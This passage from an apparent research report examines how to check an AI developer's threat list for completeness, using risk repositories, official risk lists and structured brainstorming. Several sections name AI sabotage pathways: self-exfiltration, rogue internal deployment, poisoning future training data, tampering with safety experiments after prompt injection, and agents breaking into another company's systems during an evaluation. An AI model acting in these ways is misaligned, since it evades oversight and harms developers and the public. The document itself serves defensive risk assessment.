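All eight sabotage pathways have the same best match, subdomain 7.1, so a seeded-omission test is easy to try on paper. If Anthropic had omitted any one of the first seven pathways, every subdomain would have kept its current status, and the omission would not have shown up in the crosswalk. If it had omitted the eighth (decision sabotage within governments), subdomain 5.2 would have had no match, which might or might not have led a reviewer back to governments. At this level of detail, the detection rate for a missing sabotage pathway is therefore close to zero.

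The results are better for whole threat models. Omitting sabotage would have left 7.1 without a best match, and omitting automated R&D would have done the same to 7.2. But either weapons threat model could have been omitted without the mapping showing it, because the other would still have matched 4.2. The right-hand column can also mislead. Automated R&D touches 7.1, so a reviewer who counted any match as coverage might not have noticed that sabotage was missing. Only best matches should count as coverage, and the other matches should prompt further questions.

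The leaks pathway, which Anthropic dropped after 2025, is a more realistic test. Its best match would also have been 7.1, so its absence doesn't affect that row. It would have partly matched 2.1 too, because that subdomain's definition includes "loss of confidential intellectual property". Reading the whole definition might have led a reviewer to think of a model leaking a developer's secrets, but a reviewer who read only the heading, about compromise of privacy, would have classed 2.1 as a scope exclusion.

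In August 2026 Anthropic made its completeness claim a numbered step of its argument, "Threat modeling is sufficient". According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the argument for this step is essentially that the company tried its best to think of pathways. Matching the August list to the Repository's subdomains would add almost nothing to that argument, because the list's eight pathways are much the same as before and would all fall under subdomain 7.1 again.

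Reviewers can get more detail by using the subdomains as an index to the database. In the April 2025 version, subdomain 7.1 held about 110 of the 1,612 entries (7%). Two people could read those in a day and compare each one with the eight pathways. They could also filter by the Causal Taxonomy, for example to unintentional risks caused by AI systems, which would draw attention to innocent mistakes again. But the entries may include few pathways as specific as "Poisoning the training data of future models", because they come from general frameworks, many of which contain only a sentence or two on each risk.

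### Shared blind spots and late additions

The Repository can contain only what someone has already published in a suitable form. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one category of risk, one industry or one location. They had practical reasons for this, but excluding single-category documents removes much of the work that would be most useful for finding missing pathways. For example, the paper by Balesni and colleagues, which presents seven scenarios, would probably not qualify because it is entirely about scheming.

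The 74 documents are also not all independent of one another. All but five date from after 2020, and several are closely related to the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues that became the starting point for the Domain Taxonomy. If authors copy their categories from earlier lists, the same omission can recur in dozens of frameworks, so a threat that appears in none of the 74 could still be serious.

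New threats can take a long time to reach the Repository. The first version had no subdomain for multi-agent risks, so a developer who checked a threat list against it in August 2024 would have had no subdomain to remind them to consider AI systems colluding. Multi-agent risks became the 24th subdomain in 2025, and even in the March 2026 paper they appear in only 7% of frameworks, or about five documents. Copies of the taxonomy lag further behind. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, still described the taxonomy as having 23 categories.

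The Repository also adds individual documents late. It did not include a 2023 British government paper on frontier AI until Version 4, in December 2025. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced a plan for quarterly updates in 2025, but only two came out. There has been no new version since Version 4, so a reviewer who uses the Repository at the end of 2026 is working from a list that includes nothing published that year. AI systems have changed a great deal in that time, so reviewers should look for newer frameworks themselves.

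### The makers' own account of its limits

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Usually only one person extracted or coded each entry, and they write that using two people would have reduced the risk of bias and error. They tried to limit this risk by practising on the same documents beforehand, keeping close to the original wording and discussing difficult cases. They have not tested whether people outside the team would sort new risks in the same way. That missing test matters more for a crosswalk than errors in the original coding, because outsiders do the sorting, and it is another reason to use two matchers.

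They also acknowledge that leaving out specialised taxonomies makes the Repository less useful for narrow fields, and they suggest that people in those fields use specialised lists. They accept suggestions for updates through a public form and plan to review them twice a year. If they can no longer maintain the Repository, they promise to say on the website that it has become a static archive.

The Repository does not cover how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. The team has since addressed severity with a Delphi study of experts, but the lack of interactions is a serious limitation for checking a safety case. A list of separate risks would miss a threat that, like the Browns Ferry fire, arises only from a combination, such as a skilled attacker obtaining a stolen model.

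Despite these limits, Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment", and suggest that developers use the taxonomies to structure safety cases. "Ensuring" is too strong, because a developer can address all 24 subdomains and still miss the pathway that matters. Checking a safety case against the taxonomy used to write it would also find very little. In 2024 Slattery justified the project more modestly, saying that decision-makers might unknowingly rely on incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots". The Repository is well suited to that problem, at least where someone else has already identified the risks they missed.

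### Security catalogues

Subdomain 2.2 puts all vulnerabilities in AI systems and all attacks on them in a single row. Security specialists keep much more detailed lists. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists individual techniques for attacking AI systems, grouped by the attacker's purpose, from reconnaissance to stealing data and causing damage. OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, lists ten leading risks for applications built on language models, including prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the text a model reads), poisoned training data and "excessive agency" (giving a model more permissions or independence than its task requires).

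The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records individual flaws in named products. Its 2026 release added 277 reports, including one of a prompt injection in the program GPT Academic that let an attacker run code on the machine. Most of these flaws are too specific to list as separate threats. They are more useful for checking whether a listed pathway covers the ways people have already broken into AI systems.

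These catalogues mostly assume a human attacker who is trying to break into a system. A sabotaging model would already be inside, often with legitimate access to code and data. Reviewers can allow for this by considering each technique with the model as the attacker. For "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", they could ask which of the listed methods of stealing data a model with Claude's permissions could use.

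Some prompt injection attacks also have no obvious place in any of Anthropic's threat models. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a document, and a Claude model working at an AI company reads them and tampers with a safety experiment. The February 2026 sabotage threat model is about AI "autonomously causing harm", which doesn't quite describe a model following an attacker's instructions. The two weapons threat models cover human misuse, but only for chemical and biological weapons.

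## Comparing a threat list with scientific reports and official risk lists

A risk repository is meant to include every published risk. Scientific reports and official lists cover a selected few, and describe how good the evidence is or what companies must do about each one. A gap in the threat list therefore matters more when the missing risk comes from one of these reports or lists. A threat list may have no match for a subdomain of the MIT repository simply because the subdomain is trivial for the system in question, but the developer needs a good reason for leaving out a risk that a large group of experts singled out as serious.

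It also makes omissions harder to interpret. A short list may omit a threat because its authors never thought of it, considered it minor, or had no mandate to discuss it. Reviewers should therefore find out how the authors chose their risks before starting a crosswalk.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It is the second edition in a series that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and it came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a team of more than 30 writers, who have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations.

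Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of civil society and industry. The countries named include China but not the United States. The 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopt feedback "where appropriate", so none of these reviewers has a veto.

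The report covers eight risks in three groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues describe the state of the evidence for each risk, which helps reviewers judge whether an omission is material. For example, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A developer with a comparable model would find it hard to argue that this threat is immaterial. The evidence on jobs is much weaker. There is no effect yet on overall employment, but there are some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few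 occupations, such as writing.

This edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, and uses only evidence published before December 2025. It describes that evidence as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but limited to modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. Because models have become better at telling a test from real use, dangerous capabilities could also go unnoticed before release, and people are unlikely to think of pathways that depend on capabilities they haven't noticed.

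The project's leaders doubt that a yearly report is enough. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as their reason for publishing a first "Key Update" to the 2025 edition. A second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed on 25 November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

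### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. According to Minkara, its 40 members come from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations, and serve for three years from February 2026. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report with findings in seven domains, including economics, security, human rights and child safety.

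Despite this breadth, the panel says it tries to cover only "some of the most pressing" risks. It also excludes military uses of AI, because the resolution that created it limits it to civilian matters. The panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions on some questions, including how much AI helps non-state groups misuse biology and chemistry, and how the effects of AI on individuals add up to effects on a society. A developer cannot dismiss either threat by pointing to the panel's uncertainty, because a poorly understood risk may still be large.

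The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The first appeared on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, listed three ingredients of a loss of control: the system has a goal that people did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. He said all three had now occurred together outside the laboratory.

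Seven months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because the February report considered systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, while the panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop this incident, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But a developer who had cited the February statement as a reason to leave loss of control off a threat list would have needed to revisit that decision by the autumn.

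Reviewers can also use the incident to test a list's pathways. Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways include "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "Persistent rogue internal deployment", but no heading describes an agent that breaks into another company's systems during an evaluation, though the text under those headings may well cover it. A reviewer who starts from the incident has something more specific to look for than "loss of control".

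### The EU's risk identification duty

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. The July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to do so. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names some risks and, unlike most outside lists, also sets out a procedure for finding them.

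Under Commitment 2, companies that sign the Code must identify the systemic risks from each model. The procedure in Measure 2.1 has an open part and a fixed part. For the open part, the company

1. compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic, starting from five broad types;
2. analyses the nature and sources of each one;
3. decides which are in fact systemic risks from this model.

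When compiling the list, the company must take into account general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific advisers. Every signatory must also include four fixed risks, whatever this process identifies. Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" scenarios for every identified risk, and a later commitment requires the company to model how the harm could come about.

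The five types are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company can therefore identify a threat in the first step and legitimately drop it in the third. Reviewers should ask for the longer first list and the reason for each deletion, which would show which threats are missing because they were out of scope.

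The appendix also lists potential sources of risk, which may be its most useful part for finding missing pathways. It lists 14 capabilities (such as automating AI research), 10 propensities (such as "colluding" with other AI systems) and 13 affordances and other factors, which concern what a model has access to and how people use it. Taking one from each group gives 14 × 10 × 13 = 1,820 combinations, too many to analyse in full, but even a few can expose a gap. For example, a well-meaning but unreliable model that can use tools and has access to critical infrastructure could cause an accident, which resembles the innocent mistakes missing from Anthropic's sabotage pathways. Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to consider whether one risk could trigger others, a prompt that most lists lack.

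The four risks in the fixed part are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

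Signing the Code is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the duties in the AI Act are mandatory. GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, gives 2 August 2026 as the end of the grace period for enforcement. If that date held, the EU can now enforce the Act's duty to assess systemic risks, even against companies that have not signed the Code. Samwald and colleagues also state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

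CSET notes that signatories must carry out the whole risk management process whenever they make a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model. The Code's four named risks may become outdated, but the requirement to consider incidents should bring newer threats into the open-ended part of the procedure. For instance, after the Hugging Face break-in, a signatory with similar agents would have had to take it into account.

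A company could follow every step and still leave a pathway off its threat list, because it decides for itself how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

### How developers choose their risk domains

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its own account in June 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is a survey of the safety frameworks of its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These frameworks are the companies' policies for the most extreme risks, and the Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for one:

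- The model adds to the danger that existing tools, such as search engines, already pose.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible, with too little warning for developers to respond.

Developers look for such risks through threat modelling. They may start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could contribute to it. They may also start with a capability and ask how it could lead to harm. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Developers then examine promising candidates with forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies. Some also study how people use released models or consult experts from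 fields that their frameworks don't yet cover.

The Forum finds an emerging consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that pursue unintended goals or rapidly improve themselves. "Consensus" overstates the agreement, because each member's framework has risks in at least two of the three domains, so a developer could leave one out entirely and still fit the description.

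The four features are sensible for deciding where to spend effort, but they exclude some of the threats that a completeness check is supposed to find. A new kind of threat may have no credible pathway on record because nobody has studied it. The Forum acknowledges that developers have little evidence to go on and must allow for realistic advances without becoming too speculative. Slow harms fit the fourth feature poorly, however large they might eventually become.

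### Manipulation in three lists

The status of manipulation depends on which list is used. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a form of malicious use. They report that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not widespread. Signatories of the EU Code must identify and analyse manipulation as one of four required risks, however thin the evidence. The Forum's taxonomy does not list it as a consensus domain.

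The Forum doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that manipulation usually works gradually, without the sudden onset that the fourth feature describes. The Forum also says that most jurisdictions recognise the risks in these frameworks, while cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. Political persuasion is probably one of those other risks.

The table shows the effect by comparing the four threat models in Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* of February 2026 with the three outside lists. As in the earlier crosswalk, one person did the matching, using headings and short definitions.

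| Risk | International AI Safety Report | EU Code | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Own section | Named | Consensus domain | Two threat models |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No section | Named | Consensus domain | No match |
| Cyberattacks by people using AI | Own section | Named | Consensus domain | No match |
| Loss of control | Own section | Named | Within autonomous behaviour | Sabotage; partly automated R&D |
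| Manipulation by people using AI | Own section | Named | Absent | No match |
| Unreliable systems | Own section | Listed as a source of risk | Absent | Partly, as "innocent mistakes" |
| Effects on jobs and human autonomy | Two sections | Not named | Absent | No match |

A reviewer who compared Anthropic's list only with the Forum's would have no reason to question the omission of manipulation, but comparing it with either of the other two would give them one. The closest pathway in Anthropic's list, "Decision sabotage within major governments", covers a model acting on its own, not a person using a model to sway voters. Anthropic may have reasons for leaving manipulation out of this report, or may cover it elsewhere, but a reviewer can ask about the omission.

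Cyberattacks are an even clearer case. All three outside lists give them a separate heading. The MIT repository puts them in the same subdomain as weapons, so a threat list that includes weapons but omits cyberattacks can seem to cover that subdomain. A short list with well-chosen headings is a better check for this omission than a long one.

The UN panel gives reviewers more evidence for judging whether it matters that the threat list omits manipulation. It cites research in which additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and reports that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In one laboratory study, a model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. People in an experiment have agreed to read what the model writes, so effects in a real election could be much smaller. Still, these results make it hard to dismiss the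 threat without an argument.

### Expert review and its limits

The best reason to trust a list like the International AI Safety Report's is that many people with varied backgrounds have read it. More than 100 experts contributed, and the reviewers included companies and about 30 civil society groups. For the list to omit a whole category of serious, familiar risk by mistake, all of these people would have to overlook it, or those who noticed would have to fail to persuade the writers. Comparing a threat list with a list like this should therefore have a fairly high chance of revealing a missing category.

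For pathways it will be much lower, because eight sections cannot list every route to harm. The number of reviewers is also less reassuring than it sounds, because they commented on a draft that already had headings. The fault-tree experiments found that people who read an existing list tend to overlook what is missing from it, so even a hundred people reading the same headings may overlook the same things.

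Consensus can also remove threats. Members of the UN panel affirm broad agreement with its findings, but none has to endorse every point. A threat that only three of the 40 members take seriously might be reduced to a vague sentence or left out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the difficulty as balancing scientific independence with political legitimacy. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, gives an example of what agreed wording can leave out. He objects that the panel's definition of AI omits the people who develop and train the models, even though the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A reviewer who started from that definition might look for things an AI system could do and overlook bad decisions by its developer.

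Scope limits leave risks uncovered when each group expects another to cover them. Bengio and colleagues left out several broad concerns partly because the UN panel would address them. The panel does discuss bias, privacy and the environment, but it may not discuss military AI, and the International AI Safety Report has no section on that either. A reviewer could read both groups' reports in full without being prompted to consider a model that sabotages military infrastructure, a scenario that Balesni and colleagues describe.

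A report's age matters more for AI than for most subjects. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly three to eight times in the year after the International AI Safety Report's evidence cut-off. On CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the panel reports a success rate of 83.1% for 2026 preview models, up from 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier. A threat that was reasonable to omit when the rate was 22.6% may need to be included now. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Reviewers will need to check incident reports and new research in the meantime.

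The three public documents also have people in common. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and led one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. Marietje Schaake and Daniel Privitera helped lead the drafting of the Code and advised on the International AI Safety Report. Two of that report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, which also cites the report as a source. This overlap is not improper, because the field is small and the people are well qualified. But a reviewer should not count the inclusion of loss of control in all three documents as three separate discoveries. The same people may also have overlooked any threat that is missing from all three.

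### Agreement with an industry list

The problem is worse when the developer helped shape the outside list. The Frontier Model Forum drew its three domains from the frameworks of its members, which include Anthropic. If Anthropic's list matches the Forum's, that is partly because the Forum used Anthropic's framework. Outside sources also influence developers' lists, because developers exchange information through the Forum and newer companies can model their frameworks on older ones.

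Comparing a threat list with an outside list is less informative when the outside list is likely to have the same omissions. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a threat list has a material omission, and that comparing it with an independent list would detect the omission 60% of the time. If the comparison finds nothing, the chance of an omission falls to 29%. Now suppose the outside list repeats the developer's omission in 80% of cases. The comparison can succeed only in the other 20%, so the detection rate drops to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and finding nothing lowers the chance of an omission only from 50% to 47%. For the same reason, a developer gains little by pointing out that its threat list follows industry consensus.

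A mismatch with an industry list is much stronger evidence than a match. Shared authorship makes two lists more alike, so any remaining difference deserves attention. Cyberattacks are an example of such a difference, and Anthropic can't easily dismiss it by saying that its own industry body has misunderstood its business.

Reviewers can judge how much one list influenced another by comparing the lists' publication dates, authors, reviewers and citations. They can also look for unusual features that both lists share, such as an odd way of dividing a domain, since independent authors would be unlikely to make the same choice. If the influence is strong, reviewers should treat the two lists as one source and look for another.

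### A test of external coherence

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) makes comparison with outside sources a formal part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues worry that a decision-maker may receive a polished safety case, perhaps written partly by AI, without really understanding it. One of their remedies is a test of "external coherence". Whoever writes the safety case must show that it agrees sufficiently with outside information, and explain any surprising disagreement.

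A developer comparing its threat list with official risk lists would explain why it left out any risk that an official list includes. It would also explain any threat it found that no official list contains, which might be missing because the official lists are out of date.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two examples. In the first, a fictional robotics company wants to use an AI coding agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, and the danger is that the agent is scheming. Their safety case built on an existing one from Google DeepMind, and they compared it with literature on AI, safety-critical systems and the risk from human insiders. The second example was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. This let them try the method where the uncertainty and the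 stakes are far greater.

They judged the search for external coherence to be one of the two most valuable additions to current safety case practice. The other was a search for simplifications in the argument, to check that each is close enough to the truth. Their wider findings include a pathway that a developer could easily forget, which is an attack on the assurance process itself, for example on the tools and records people use to decide whether a system is safe.

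The result is encouraging, but one of the researchers had helped devise the method they were testing, and they played the roles in the robotics example themselves. Two examples are also too few to estimate a detection rate. A seeded-omission test on the robotics company's safety case would be a natural next step.

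## Structured brainstorming by experts and language models

Repositories and official lists contain only threats that somebody has already published. To look for others, reviewers can ask language models or people who know the system to think of ways it could cause serious harm. Participants can draw on details that no general catalogue contains, such as which internal tools a model can use. This gives a brainstorming session a better chance of finding a missing pathway, though how much better depends on how the organiser runs it.

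### Planning a session

To check a list of sabotage pathways like Anthropic's, a developer could invite eight people to brainstorm, including engineers who know what the model has access to, security staff, someone who has investigated fraud or sabotage by employees, and a specialist in the work the model will do. Some should come from outside the company, although the evidence that outsiders are more imaginative is thin. In Rollier and Turner's *Creativity in Strategic Planning* (1992), two retired planning executives judged business plans by 41 employees of a company and 23 academics who advised it. They rated the academics' plans as more creative (3.8 against 3.4 out of 5) and more proactive. But these were only two of 18 questions, and about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance even when there is no real difference.

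The participants should start with a description of what the system can do, which data and tools it can reach, who uses it, and what counts as serious harm. They should not see the threat list at first, because the 1978 fault-tree experiments suggest that seeing it would make them overlook threats it omits. Hiding the list also lets the organiser count how many of the listed threats the participants think of unaided.

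The organiser can run the session using the nominal group technique, which management researchers developed around 1970. Everyone silently writes down ideas alone for perhaps 20 minutes. A facilitator then goes round the table, writing up one idea at a time from each person without comment, until nobody has any left. The group discusses the ideas to clarify them, and members vote privately on which matter most. In a completeness check, the votes can decide which threats to investigate first but not which to discard, because a threat that only one person takes seriously would fall to the bottom of the list.

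In the structured what-if technique, a facilitator prompts the team with questions that begin "What if" or "How could". Safety engineers devised it as a quicker alternative to the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a chemical plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each. A team using the what-if technique considers larger parts of a system. The table shows both techniques adapted to a model that writes code at an AI company.

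| Prompt | Example question |
|---|---|
| No | What if the model finds a flaw in a safety test and does not report it? |
| More | What if it gives another program more access than the task needs? |
| Other than | What if it sends a confidential file to someone outside the company? |
| Early | What if it starts a training run before a safety check has finished? |
| By accident | What if it does any of these without meaning to? |
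| As well as | What if someone is trying to steal the model at the same time? |

The prompt "other than" leads to leaks, which is the pathway Anthropic dropped after 2025, and "by accident" leads to innocent mistakes, which none of Anthropic's eight pathways covers. Someone who already knows the answers can easily choose prompts that lead to them, so the organiser should choose the prompts before reading the threat list.

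Afterwards, two people separately merge the duplicates. The main danger is that they file a specific idea under a broad heading, for example treating "the model emails confidential research to a rival" as a form of self-exfiltration. They should keep the original wording and write down why they dismissed any candidate. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting doubts about safety cases, recommends recording the underlying assumptions as well, so that reviewers can reassess a doubt if circumstances change.

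In a second round, the organiser shows everyone the threat list, and they again write alone, about harms the list would miss and about pairs of threats. Eight threats make 28 pairs, so spending five minutes on each pair would take two hours and 20 minutes. The organiser also needs to set a stopping rule in advance, such as inviting new participants until three in a row add no new candidates after duplicates are merged.

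### Groups and people working alone

The session starts in silence because people usually produce more ideas alone than in a group. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counted duplicates once, and compared this "nominal group" with a real one. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

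Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In one, 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. To test whether group members were leaving the work to others, the researchers told some participants to expect individual assessment and the rest to expect assessment only of the combined output. Individual assessment increased the number of ideas, but real groups still produced far fewer than nominal groups. Real groups averaged 32 ideas with individual assessment and 24 without it, while nominal groups averaged 84 and 65.

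Another experiment tested fear of criticism. Students working alone normally averaged about 47 ideas per topic, but only about 26 when they believed judges or fellow students would evaluate them. An organiser can allow for both results by collecting a separate list from each person and not grading it in front of colleagues.

The last experiment explained most of the gap. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their group was speaking, and they could speak only when all the lights were off.

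| Condition | Had to wait to speak | Could hear the others | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms with lights | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms with lights | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Working alone | No | No | 106 |

Waiting for a turn cut the number of ideas by half or more, whether or not people could hear one another. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, that the delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with thinking of more. Talk filled only 73% of the real groups' sessions, so lack of time does not explain the loss. In the schoolboys' experiment, groups had voiced over 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 of the 15 minutes, so inviting more people is probably more useful than running a longer session.

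These two experiments had only three groups in each condition, but the general result is well supported. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the earlier research and found that real groups did worse in both the quantity and quality of their ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

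For a completeness check, the number of ideas matters less than whether one of them is the missing threat. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, nominal groups had more good ideas (13 against 3 under individual assessment), but raters counted an idea as good if it was original and feasible. There are many acceptable ways to improve relations between two groups of people, whereas a threat list may lack just one material entry. More variations on stolen passwords will not help if the missing threat is an accident. The average quality of ideas was about the same in both kinds of group, so somebody checking a longer list will find more poor ideas as well as more good ones.

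### The premortem

People who have worked on a plan may find it hard to imagine it failing, or awkward to mention how it could. The psychologist Gary Klein's premortem addresses this by having them assume that the plan has failed. Collins describes the procedure in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team and announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down every possible reason for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Finally, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

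This is close to the nominal group technique, but with a different question. For a threat list, the question could be: "It is 2028, and this model has helped to cause a catastrophe. How did it happen?" In the second round, the organiser can add that the cause was not on the threat list. Using several different catastrophes would be wise, because a single vivid one could lead everyone to the same few causes.

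Klein's evidence was a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, but Klein's widely read 2007 article described the result as a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons "correctly". Even if that were true, it would make little difference to a weak check. A check that detected 30% of material omissions would then detect 39%. If the threat list had a 50% chance of a material omission beforehand, finding none would lower that chance to 38% instead of 41%.

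Rollier and Turner found a smaller effect with more experienced people. Each of their 64 participants wrote two business plans, one looking ahead and one looking back from an imagined future in which the company had succeeded. They wrote an average of 13.5 planning statements when looking ahead and 15.0 when looking back, an increase of 11%. Judges saw no difference in the average quality of the statements or in how many a company could carry out. The participants were explaining a success, so the result may not carry over to explaining a disaster.

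A 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff is more relevant because it included real omissions. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a real project that had missed some serious risks. A panel that did not know which technique each team had used found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at identifying the risks that the real project had missed, which is similar to what a seeded-omission test measures. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

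That is the best evidence for using a premortem to check a threat list, but it comes from only about 20 teams. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, they also began by writing alone, so some of their advantage could have come from that rather than from imagining a failure.

Premortems also reduce confidence. In a 2010 study that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students assess a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined a success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference.

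Lower confidence could help reviewers who are too sure that a threat list is complete, although none of these studies tested whether the lower figure was more accurate. In the 2010 study, after the students had thought of solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. This suggests that reviewers should estimate the chance of an omission before anyone proposes fixes.

### Language models as participants

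Language models can work through thousands of prompts, which would bore a person, so they seem well suited to this task. An organiser judging their usefulness would want to know how many of the threats on an expert list they recover, how many valid ones they add, and how many of their suggestions are wrong. The recent studies each report only some of these figures, mostly for cars and machinery.

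Much of the research is about defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. A missing threat is a defeater for the claim that the threat list is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as unfinished until its writers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. That requirement makes automation attractive. *CoDefeater* (2024), an early attempt at automation, tested language models on two case studies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes such methods as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

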